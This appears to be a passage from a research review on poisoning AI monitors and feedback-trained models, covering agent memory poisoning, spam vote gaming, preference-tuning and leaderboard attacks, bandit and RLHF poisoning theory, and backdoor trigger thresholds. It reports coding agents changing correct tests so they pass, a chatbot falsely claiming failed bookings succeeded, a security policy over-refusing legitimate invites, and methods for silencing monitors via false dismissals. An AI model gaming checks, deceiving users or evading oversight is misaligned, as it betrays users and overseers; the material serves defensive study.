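The second row of the table is the most relevant to truthful poisoning. In the full attack, every case came with an invented catastrophe, such as a hurricane that stranded a traveller because the agent hadn't checked the weather before booking. Without these stories, the success rate fell to between 10% and 18%. Most of the full attack's success therefore came from the invented stories, though correct but unrepresentative cases still misled the agents some of the time by themselves.

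In counterexample search, the agent looks for a wider range of cases before it turns an observation into a rule, which lowers α in the model. This search prevented roughly a third to a half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining attack success to the invented catastrophes. Removing the written rule helped less. When agents saw the ten cases without summarising them, the attack still affected 47% of maths problems, 34% of medical questions and 65% of tool requests.

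### From odd cases to dismissed alarms

An alarm-review agent that stores lessons could make the same kind of mistake by turning a few correct dismissals into an overly broad rule. The risk depends partly on α. In a queue that receives hundreds of reports a week, an adversary will rarely supply most of the cases. But some systems don't learn from the whole queue. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, drafts each lesson from one analyst's comment on one email. If that email is a lookalike, α is effectively 1, and only the analyst and the software's comparison with earlier feedback can prevent a bad lesson.

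OEP's agents learn from task outcomes, which the adversary describes in the submitted cases, whereas alarm monitors learn from reviewers' dismissals. An adversary who sends a monitor lookalikes controls only the events, while an honest reviewer writes the verdict and any reason for it. That reviewer has no motive to add a catastrophe, so the lower success rates are the better guide for monitors. But those rates come from maths, medicine and tool use, so they are not estimates for a phishing queue.

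The errors also would not help an adversary who wants fewer alarms. The medical agent became overly cautious about severe diseases, and the travel agent checked the weather too often. A monitor with the same bias would raise more alarms.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found a similar bias in an actual defence, SED. It uses a language model to judge what an agent has done, and writes a new security rule whenever the judge finds harm. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content the agent read, and this instruction led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly called this harmful, but SED then wrote a rule that was too broad, and the agent began refusing legitimate requests to add or invite people. The agent completed all 50 such tasks with an unpoisoned memory, but only 18 after a single poisoned episode. It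 still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials.

This is truthful poisoning in one sense, since SED learned a bad lesson from a correct verdict, but it caused false alarms and no additional misses. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, including forged evidence and a flood of extra memories, and all five failed. They don't seem to have tried lookalikes, which are unlikely to work against SED because it writes rules only after a verdict of harm and so learns nothing from a dismissal.

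Correct experience can also make agents less careful. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes poisoning an agent's reusable skills with verified successes. A success shows only that a behaviour works under the conditions of one task. According to Noor and Jiang, the attack removes those conditions, so the agent later uses the skill where it does harm.

### The closest tests of the full sequence

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the full sequence, in which an adversary causes events that resemble violations, honest reviewers dismiss the alarms, and the monitor updates on those dismissals and then misses a real violation. The closest is probably an experiment without an adversary.

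*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a series of failing software tests. Each test failed because the developers had deliberately changed the code without updating the test. The agent couldn't edit the code, and the right response was to correct the test. After ten such repairs, the agent's notes often contained a rule to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code.

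The researchers then gave the agent 50 new cases in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. Instead, after dealing correctly with ten false alarms, it often silenced a real one by changing the test so that it passed.

| Claude model | No memory | Transcript of the ten repairs | The agent's own notes |
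|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of sessions in which the agent silenced a correct test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so in 36% of sessions without memory and 96% with notes. Fable 5's figure is low partly because a safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes. Excluding those sessions raises its rate to about 9%.

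For most of the models, the transcripts did little or no harm, so the damage came mainly from the notes. Both Sonnet models silenced more than half of the correct tests after just one repair, not ten.

The result also weakens a premise of truthful poisoning, that the monitor can't tell lookalikes from violations. These agents could tell them apart, since each function came with a description of what it was supposed to do, and the Claude models nearly always handled the broken safeguards properly without memory. When they had notes, they often ignored the same descriptions. A monitor that relies on stored lessons might therefore fail even when it has the feature it needs to recognize a violation.

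These results call for caution because each rate for notes rests on only six sets of notes per model. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 41% after ten repairs to 18% after fifteen, so a lot may depend on how a particular note is worded. The ten repairs also contained no genuine failures. An adversary would want to arrange such a run, but a real stream of work would probably include some failures. The agent itself decided that the tests were out of date, so no reviewer dismissed anything. Liang and colleagues have shown that an agent can go from handling false alarms correctly to staying silent about real faults, but they did not test whether an outsider could cause this through someone else's verdicts.

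Older and simpler systems show other parts of the sequence. In the simulated company that Canale used, the software tuned one set of detection rules during a 12-hour warm-up by suppressing each rule for the users and machines whose harmless activity triggered it. This tuning cut recall, the share of attacks that the system finds, by two thirds on new types of attack. The alarms behind every suppression really were false, and nobody had tampered with the warm-up.

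Field data show that people make similar exceptions and tend to keep them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers of the public SigmaHQ rules added exclusions 1,642 times over nine years and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. One exclusion from 2021 exempted a standard Windows program from a rule meant to catch password theft from memory. An adversary who used lookalikes to prompt such an exclusion would have a lasting effect, but the study found no case of this.

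Nelson came close to reproducing the full sequence with the spam filter SpamBayes. In his "pseudospam" attack, he trained the filter on attack emails labelled as legitimate and measured how much spam it then let through. He also ran the experiment with the same kind of emails labelled as spam. Since he assigned the labels himself, the experiment doesn't show that an honest reader would have labelled the emails legitimate. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) covers only the final miss. Its alert-triage model dismisses alerts containing a certain string because someone deliberately trained it to.

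Some monitors could be poisoned this way without retraining. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) describes a monitor that compares each suspected attack with past false alarms and raises no alarm if they are similar enough. An adversary might need only one correctly dismissed false alarm that resembles the planned attack.

Security researchers have known about the gap since at least 2021. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, published that year, presents a detector that learns from analysts' labels to spot malicious use of ordinary system commands. The paper notes that an adversary might poison the detector by generating activity that analysts would label as benign, and leaves a detailed investigation to future work. It adds that the attack might fail because analysts who receive a burst of strange commands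 will investigate the computer that produced them, and may well find the intruder before the detector has learned anything.

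## Poisoning with false feedback

An adversary who controls some of the reviewers doesn't need lookalike events, because those reviewers can dismiss the alarms that real violations set off. Inside a company, this would take a corrupt or deceived analyst, which is hard to arrange. But email providers and chatbot companies collect verdicts from ordinary users, and an adversary can pose as one by opening or stealing an account. Most of the evidence about dishonest verdicts comes from services like these.

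### Spammers who vote on spam

Webmail providers let users vote on whether a message is spam, and use the votes to filter everybody's mail. A "not spam" vote on a message already in the spam folder dismisses the filter's decision as a false alarm. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using bots to control large numbers of hijacked accounts. When spam arrived in these accounts, the bots voted that it was legitimate, which Ramachandran and colleagues call vote gaming. The votes mislabeled the spam, so the internet addresses it came from could keep sending for longer.

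A spammer with hijacked accounts can both send messages to those accounts and use them to vote that the messages are not spam. Honest recipients can still report the messages, but not all of them will. In a hypothetical campaign that reaches 10,000 honest users, 1% of whom report it as spam, 300 hijacked accounts voting "not spam" would outvote the 100 honest users who reported it, despite being only about 3% of the recipients.

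Earlier detectors probably missed the voting accounts because they looked for accounts that send spam. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) describes SpamTracker, which groups senders by the domains they write to. A detector of this kind has nothing to group when an account only votes and sends no mail. Checking votes one at a time wouldn't help much either, because people rescue legitimate mail from the spam folder every day, and a single false vote looks just like an honest one. Spammers are easier to recognise by their coordination, since one campaign needs many accounts to vote the same way.

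Ramachandran and colleagues therefore clustered the accounts. Their method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and they report that it was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding accounts that send spam.

If the provider had 100 million innocent accounts, the method would wrongly flag 0.17% of them, or 170,000, about 15% of the 1.1 million. Ignoring those people's votes would do little harm, but it would be very harmful to close their accounts.

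Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He also described people reporting legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. False abuse reports like these would make a monitor raise more false alarms, whereas the spammers wanted it to miss real spam.

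Adversaries do attack feedback systems, repeatedly and on a large scale, but it is much less clear how well the attacks work. Bursztein calls the Gmail campaigns attempts. Neither Bursztein nor the abstract of the vote-gaming study gives a figure for how much extra spam got through or indicates how long a filter took to recover. Spammers presumably keep doing this because they think it's worthwhile, but they could be wrong. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one part wouldn't necessarily have let a message through.

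*Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) reports that spam filters that are nearly perfect when trained on accurate labels can get worse, or even break, when the labels contain real users' mistakes. Coordinated false feedback should do more damage than honest mistakes, because mistakes are spread across all sorts of mail and partly cancel out, while a spam campaign's votes all push the filter in the same direction.

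### Voting a false claim into a language model

Chatbot companies also often collect votes, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and use them for preference tuning. A dishonest voter seems to have little power here, because the model writes every answer and the voter can only encourage something it was already producing.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this. Their attacker is an ordinary user who controls only the prompts and the votes. The attacker prompts the model to choose roughly at random between a true answer and a false one, and approves the false one when it appears. After preference tuning on these votes, the model is more likely to give the false answer to ordinary questions about the subject.

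The random choice is important. Take a simplified model that has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote on the false answer raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more so. But the attacker can cast that upvote only when the false answer appears, which happens in a share p of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

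p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. At p = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller.

Real models came close enough to an even split for a strong push. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the small model that Hillel and colleagues used for their main experiments, gave it 68% of the time. By the formula above, even a 68% rate produces 87% of the greatest possible push.

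Before testing this attack, Hillel and colleagues measured the effect of preference tuning when an attacker can write training examples directly. They trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. The model then picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and asserted it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. These results are an upper bound, since ordinary users cannot write to the training data, but they show that preference tuning can change a model's factual claims as well as its tone and manners.

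The attacker who could only prompt and vote did less well. The results below use the same number of examples and the same 10% share of poison.

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure choice in multiple choice | False or insecure open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

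A model that guessed on the two-option multiple-choice questions would score 50%, so the change from before the attack is more informative than the final score. For the fictional animal, the rate rose from 5% to 51% with the basic attack, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question that other people would later ask. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34%, which was already high because small models tend to make things up about the markets.

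Poisoning with false claims had only a weak effect on open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% poisoned, the model went back to its original answers when it had to write its own reply. When Hillel and colleagues used 10,000 examples and poisoned half, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. They expect more poison to eventually close the gap, but 5,000 dishonest votes out of 10,000 is already extreme.

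The results for code were different. The attacker promoted code that skips a standard check on a website's identity, which can let someone else intercept the data. After training, 60% of the model's solutions skipped the check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overwrite what it has learned with a new fact.

A monitor that labels emails harmless or phishing already gives both answers, so the attacker only needs to make one of them more common. The code result is therefore probably a better guide to what could happen to a monitor than the fictional animal result. A monitor is also uncertain about borderline emails, so the attacker might not need a special prompt to get p near one half.

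A thumbs-up is also hard to call a lie, because it means only that the user liked the answer. Someone who asks a model to pick one of two sentences and approves its choice hasn't stated anything false. But training on that approval teaches the model to prefer the sentence elsewhere, which is what the attacker is counting on. A phishing verdict is easier to check because it is either true or false.

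### How far the votes would carry

The attack may not work as well on a commercial chatbot. The two models that Hillel and colleagues trained are small, with about seven billion parameters each, and commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The researchers also simulated the votes and didn't use any company's real feedback system.

The training method seems to matter too. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the fictional-animal attack with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the false claim showed up in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The result suggests that the attack isn't unique to KTO, but it is weaker evidence that the attack works equally well with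 other training methods.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the feedback. This matters for large datasets, because an attacker who needed 10% of a million votes would have to cast 100,000. In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false choice 73% of the time. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones are mostly about unrelated things and so don't counteract them.

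If that explanation is right, the result may not carry over to a busy alarm queue. Votes on recipes and travel plans don't correct a false claim about the stock market. But honest reviewers in a phishing queue keep confirming real phishing emails of the same kind the adversary wants the monitor to ignore, and each confirmation directly counteracts the false dismissals. The attack would be more worrying for a rare kind of violation that hardly anyone else judges.

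### Moving a model up the rankings

Votes used to rank models rather than train them show more directly what happens when honest feedback counteracts false feedback. On the public site Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting a score to each, using the same formula that reward models commonly use for pairs of outputs, so a false vote distorts a leaderboard score much as false feedback distorts a learned reward.

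The site hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could get around this. Different models tend to use different words when they answer the same prompt, and a simple classifier that counted words identified a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The attacker would vote only when that model appeared. The researchers simulated the attack offline on 1.7 million real votes, so they didn't disturb the public rankings.

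| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Roughly a thousand votes could thus change the order near the top of a leaderboard built on well over a million. The adversary needs many more prompts than votes because the site chooses the models. It draws two from about 130, so any given model appears in about one prompt in 65, and most of the adversary's prompts don't show the target model. Spammers who can send mail to their own accounts can choose what they label, and so can a developer who writes the code that a scanner flags and then dismisses the alarm.

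Honest votes offered some protection. The top model had about 14,500 votes, and the attacker needed 557 votes to push it down one place. The third-placed model had about 77,500 votes, and the attacker needed 3,125 to do the same. The gaps between the models' scores also affect these numbers, but the researchers found that models with many votes were often harder to move. This differs from the financial-news experiment, probably because every honest vote about a model affects the same score that the attacker is trying to change.

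False votes may be hard to tell from honest ones. The researchers tested a detector that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It could catch an attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but an attacker who followed the public ranking in those cases looked like an ordinary user and easily avoided detection. The equivalent in a security team would be a corrupt reviewer who judges almost every alarm correctly and lies only about the few that matter.

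None of this shows that anyone has rigged the leaderboard. When the study came out, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts, and the site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote. The researchers estimated that without such defences, the main cost of the attack would be about $440 to build the classifier.

### Wrong approvals with nobody lying

Feedback can be badly wrong even when nobody means any harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In each of several rounds, they collected conversations, picked out the best- and worst-rated ones and trained the chatbot on them.

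In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to make a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A user who believed this could sincerely give it a thumbs-up. In another setting, users wanted to give in to a harmful habit, such as drug use, and approved of a chatbot that encouraged them. The chatbot had already gone through safety training and almost never behaved this way at first, but it learned to within a few rounds.

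No adversary was trying to change the chatbot, so this isn't feedback poisoning. But the training data doesn't record why an approval is wrong, so an attacker who approved of the same answers would have produced the same data. Williams and colleagues list malicious users among the possible sources of such feedback.

It seems unlikely that every user would approve of encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% did and the other 98% preferred sensible advice. The chatbot received notes about each user's character, which differed between the two groups. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave well with everybody else.

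One might expect the majority to outvote the minority, as honest reviewers can when everyone is judging the same thing. To see why that doesn't happen here, let g be the share of users who reward harmful answers. The average reward is

(1 − g)R₁ + gR₂,

where R₁ is the average approval from ordinary users and R₂ is the average approval from the others. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, harmful answers would gain a little in R₂ and lose a lot in R₁, so at g = 0.02 they wouldn't be worth it. But if it can tell the groups apart, it can raise R₂ while leaving R₁ alone. The behaviour that earns the most reward is then the same whether g is 2% or 50%, although a smaller group gives the training fewer examples to learn from.

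In the earlier phishing example, an extra feature protected the monitor by exposing the lookalikes. Here the extra feature, the notes about users, harms the monitor by separating people who give bad feedback from those who give good feedback, which keeps the good feedback from correcting the bad.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them. When one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, the chatbot suggested that reading subtitles might be tiring. The filter had removed the obvious lie, but the chatbot still had the same incentive to avoid admitting the error.

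Standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language didn't reveal much either. The chatbot trained with 2% of users giving bad feedback scored about the same as before training. The tests didn't contain the notes about users that set off the harmful behaviour.

A monitor with several reviewers might develop the same fault. For example, one reviewer might handle 2% of the alarms, all from one small office, and dismiss nearly all of them out of carelessness or for a bribe. If the monitor's input shows which office an event came from, it can learn to stop raising alarms about that office while working as usual everywhere else. The other reviewers' verdicts wouldn't correct this, because they concern other offices. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will grade it, which makes this kind of targeting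 harder. But when a security team assigns alarms by office or by system, the monitor effectively has information about who the reviewer will be.

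## How much corrupted feedback is enough

A corrupt reviewer risks exposure with every false dismissal, so the attack is much more worrying if it takes a few hundred dismissals than if it takes a third of the queue. Theorists have worked out how much corrupted feedback an attack needs against several simplified learners. For some learners, the amount hardly grows with the amount of data, while for others it is a fixed share of all the feedback. Much depends on whether honest feedback keeps correcting the judgment that the adversary wants to change.

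### Alarm or silence, over and over

The simplest learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions, receives a reward for the one it picked, and tries to maximize its total reward. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A monitor that sees only one kind of event, and either raises an alarm or stays silent, faces a bandit problem with two actions. It has to balance repeating the action that has worked best so far against trying the other one, in case the early results were unlucky. Good algorithms pick the worse action only about log T times in T rounds. This number grows very slowly, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and that of a billion is about 21.

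Jun, Ma and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that an attacker can use this efficiency against the learner. The attacker sees each action and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. They measure the attack by the total size of these changes.

Suppose that raising an alarm earns Δ more on average than silence, and that the attacker knows this. Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than Δ. The attacker never touches the reward for silence. In the data that the monitor receives, silence is now the better action, so the monitor raises an alarm only about log T times. Each alarm costs the attacker about Δ, and the total cost is therefore proportional to

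Δ log T.

Raising the reward for silence would also work, but the attacker would then have to pay in almost every round.

A real attacker wouldn't know Δ, so Jun and colleagues designed attacks that estimate it from past rewards and add a safety margin. The total corruption still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The attacks work on two standard algorithms. ε-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and UCB (upper confidence bound) gives larger bonuses to actions it has tried less often. In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner under attack chose the inferior action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

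These attacks can change a single reward by any amount, and one huge early change can put a learner off an action for a very long time. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change in rewards needed to mislead UCB to the order of √(log T). A reviewer has much less power, and can at worst turn a confirmation into a dismissal. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that even when rewards always lie between 0 and 1, about log T corrupted rewards are enough to mislead any algorithm with the usual logarithmic guarantee. An attack on UCB needs at least that many, because UCB keeps retrying every action whatever rewards it has received.

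In the earlier phishing example, the monitor's rewards are 0 for a dismissed alarm, 0.2 for silence and 1 for a confirmed alarm, and 30% of its alarms are real. Suppose it runs the version of UCB that Rangi and colleagues analyse, which adds √(8 ln t / n) to the average reward of an action it has tried n times in t rounds. If an accomplice dismisses every real alarm, the monitor will raise about 2,500 alarms in a million events and about 4,100 in a billion. Honest reviewers would dismiss 70% of these anyway, so the accomplice needs about 750 false dismissals for a million events and 1,240 for a billion. A monitor that never raised an alarm just to learn would take even fewer, because once it went silent it would stay silent without further corruption.

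All this fits false-label poisoning better than truthful poisoning. The accomplice acts after the alarm, and so wastes no effort on events that the monitor doesn't flag. Someone who sends lookalikes doesn't know in advance which ones the monitor will flag, and most of them will be wasted once it flags few events.

### When one decision affects the next

A monitor's decisions can change what data it gets later. If it isolates a suspicious laptop, it gets no more traffic from that laptop, whereas if it waits, it may detect the intruder moving on to a server. Theorists model such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner, here the monitor, is in some state s and takes an action a. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of features φ(s, a). The expected reward at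 step h is φ(s, a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a list of weights, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when an attacker can cheaply impose a target policy π† on such a learner. "Cheaply" means that the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, and that the learner still follows π† in nearly all of them. The attacker needs false weights θ† that satisfy two conditions in every state that the target policy visits:

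Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a,

φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ.

Q† is the total reward, present and future, that the learner would expect under the false weights. The target action's Q† must exceed every other action's by a margin ε, and the target action's own reward must stay unchanged. The false weights must also stay within the model's normal size limit. The attack is possible if and only if ε*, the largest margin the attacker can achieve, is greater than 0.

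When ε* is positive, the attack works much as it does on a bandit. The attacker corrupts feedback only when the learner deviates, which a good learner rarely does. But some environments have no suitable false weights, because actions share features and the attacker can't change one reward without changing others.

In an invented single-step case, a monitor sees emails about invoices, payroll and deliveries. Its model is linear, and the features of a delivery alarm lie exactly halfway between those of an invoice alarm and a payroll alarm. Alarms of each kind earn 0.30 on average, and silence earns 0.20. An adversary wants the monitor to ignore delivery emails but keep flagging the rest, to avoid suspicion. Keeping the other alarms fixes their rewards at 0.30, so the model must predict 0.30 for delivery alarms too. Silence earns 0.10 less than that, so ε* is −0.10 and no attack can succeed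 with only a little corrupted feedback. The adversary could still silence the monitor about all three kinds, but people would be much more likely to notice.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. They attacked 100 approximations that the condition classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as resistant. The attacker reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the attackable cases, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the resistant ones.

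That is good accuracy for a theory whose assumptions the original tasks don't meet. But different training runs approximated the same task differently, which could change the verdict. Resistance therefore depended on the features the learner happened to use, and a security team could hardly count on it if its monitor learned new features at every retraining.

### Changing who wins a comparison

Preference tuning uses comparisons, so an attacker can change only which of two outputs won. Researchers at the University of California, Davis have studied this attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), both online, where the learner requests comparisons as it trains, and offline, where it trains on a fixed collection.

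In the online case, *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, considers a learner that has people compare each new behaviour many times with a fixed baseline and turns the share of wins into an estimated reward. The attacker intercepts the answers, leaves those about the target behaviour alone, and replaces the rest with the answers people would give if those other behaviours were worth nothing. The proof assumes that the learner's set of possible rewards includes the resulting false ones, and that the baseline is worth nothing unless the target policy would produce it.

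The number of altered answers is at most of the order of

d² / (ε²α²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, ε is the accuracy that the learner aims for, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. The length of deployment doesn't appear, because the learner asks people only while it is unsure.

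In a simulation on an 11-by-11 grid, a learner that should have moved right, for a reward of 0.8, learned to move down, for a reward of 0.2. The number of behaviours the attacker had to tamper with grew more slowly than the total number of behaviours. However, the theorem also requires people to compare each new behaviour with the baseline many times. With the simulation's stated settings, its formula gives roughly 28 billion comparisons per behaviour, before applying an unspecified constant. No review team works on that scale, so the result is some guide to how the required tampering grows, but very little guide to how many verdicts a real attacker would need.

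For the offline case, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed an attacker who flips labels before training with DPO, the method that learns directly from pairs of answers. They assume a log-linear model, in which the probability of answer a to prompt s is proportional to exp(ψ(s, a)·θ), where ψ lists the answer's features and θ the weights. Flipping comparison i then changes the gradient, the push that training gives to the weights, by

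vᵢ = oᵢβ(ψ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − ψ(sᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where oᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on which answer won and β is a setting of DPO. The current weights θ don't appear in this expression, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. The task is to find a few flips whose effects add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the honest data at the weights that the attacker wants.

Each flip has an effect of length at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖ / (2β) flips. The true number is often higher, because effects in different directions add up to less than the sum of their lengths. Ten effects of length 1 have a combined length of 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are all at right angles. Yang, Xu and Lai use this to derive certificates that prove no attack with K flips can reach a given target.

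They also tested two search methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons. In a set of 50 comparisons, both methods found the seven flips that led to the target policy. A larger test used ten flips among 401 comparisons. In both tests, the researchers chose the flips first and defined the target as the policy those flips produced. The results therefore show that an attacker can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that seven flips could produce a policy the attacker had picked in advance.

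The lower bound gives some reason to expect otherwise. DPO sums its loss over all comparisons, so adding honest data of the same kind will usually lengthen g† in proportion, and the attacker will need proportionally more flips. Yang, Xu and Lai cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues for attackers who add new comparisons. The number they must add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

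### Count or proportion

Experiments on language models seem to suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). They mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to write gibberish after the phrase. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

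The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold for a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and *SilentCall* (2026) reports one for a trigger that makes an agent misuse its software tools. The 161 training runs in *SilentCall* varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

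| | Poisoned items needed | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Between 100 and 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

The thresholds differ by up to a factor of twenty, so 250 isn't a universal number. But in each study the count was the main factor.

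This is probably because the clean data didn't include the trigger, so adding more of it didn't contradict the poison, just as most ordinary votes didn't contradict the dishonest ones in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. In a phishing queue, honest verdicts do contradict false ones, so the proportion matters more. But the count could matter again if the adversary can give the violation a rare mark, such as an odd file name, and get reviewers to dismiss alarms about events with it.

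Honest data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, whose requests mentioned another name or no name, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and vanished when all were.

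Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists links German to the task of listing numbers, and so doesn't use German elsewhere. The ordinary lists rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. Similarly, for the monitor whose corrupt reviewer handles a single office, honest verdicts about the other offices might teach it more sharply that this office is the exception. Nobody seems to have tested this on a monitor, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that adding honest verdicts always dilutes the false ones.

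### Poison that has to survive more training

A behaviour planted with a few hundred examples may not survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their attacks, but they didn't test whether any would survive the usual later stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poison through those stages in a 4-billion-parameter model. When 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage. If the rate counts tokens, 0.0005% is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The comparison is rough, because each rate was tested only once and acting on a trigger as an agent is probably harder to learn than writing gibberish.

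An attacker who can poison several training stages may do better. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, first fine-tuned models on example answers, some of which taught the models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. They then applied preference tuning, with or without poisoned comparisons. The results below are for DPO on their smallest model.

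| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of comparisons | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

A little of the earlier poison made the later attack stronger, so some trace of it must have remained even though clean preference tuning seemed to remove it completely. The difference between poisoning one stage and poisoning both was sharper when Sanderson and colleagues trained a reward model and then tuned the language model against it. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, while poisoning both worked on the larger models but not the smallest.

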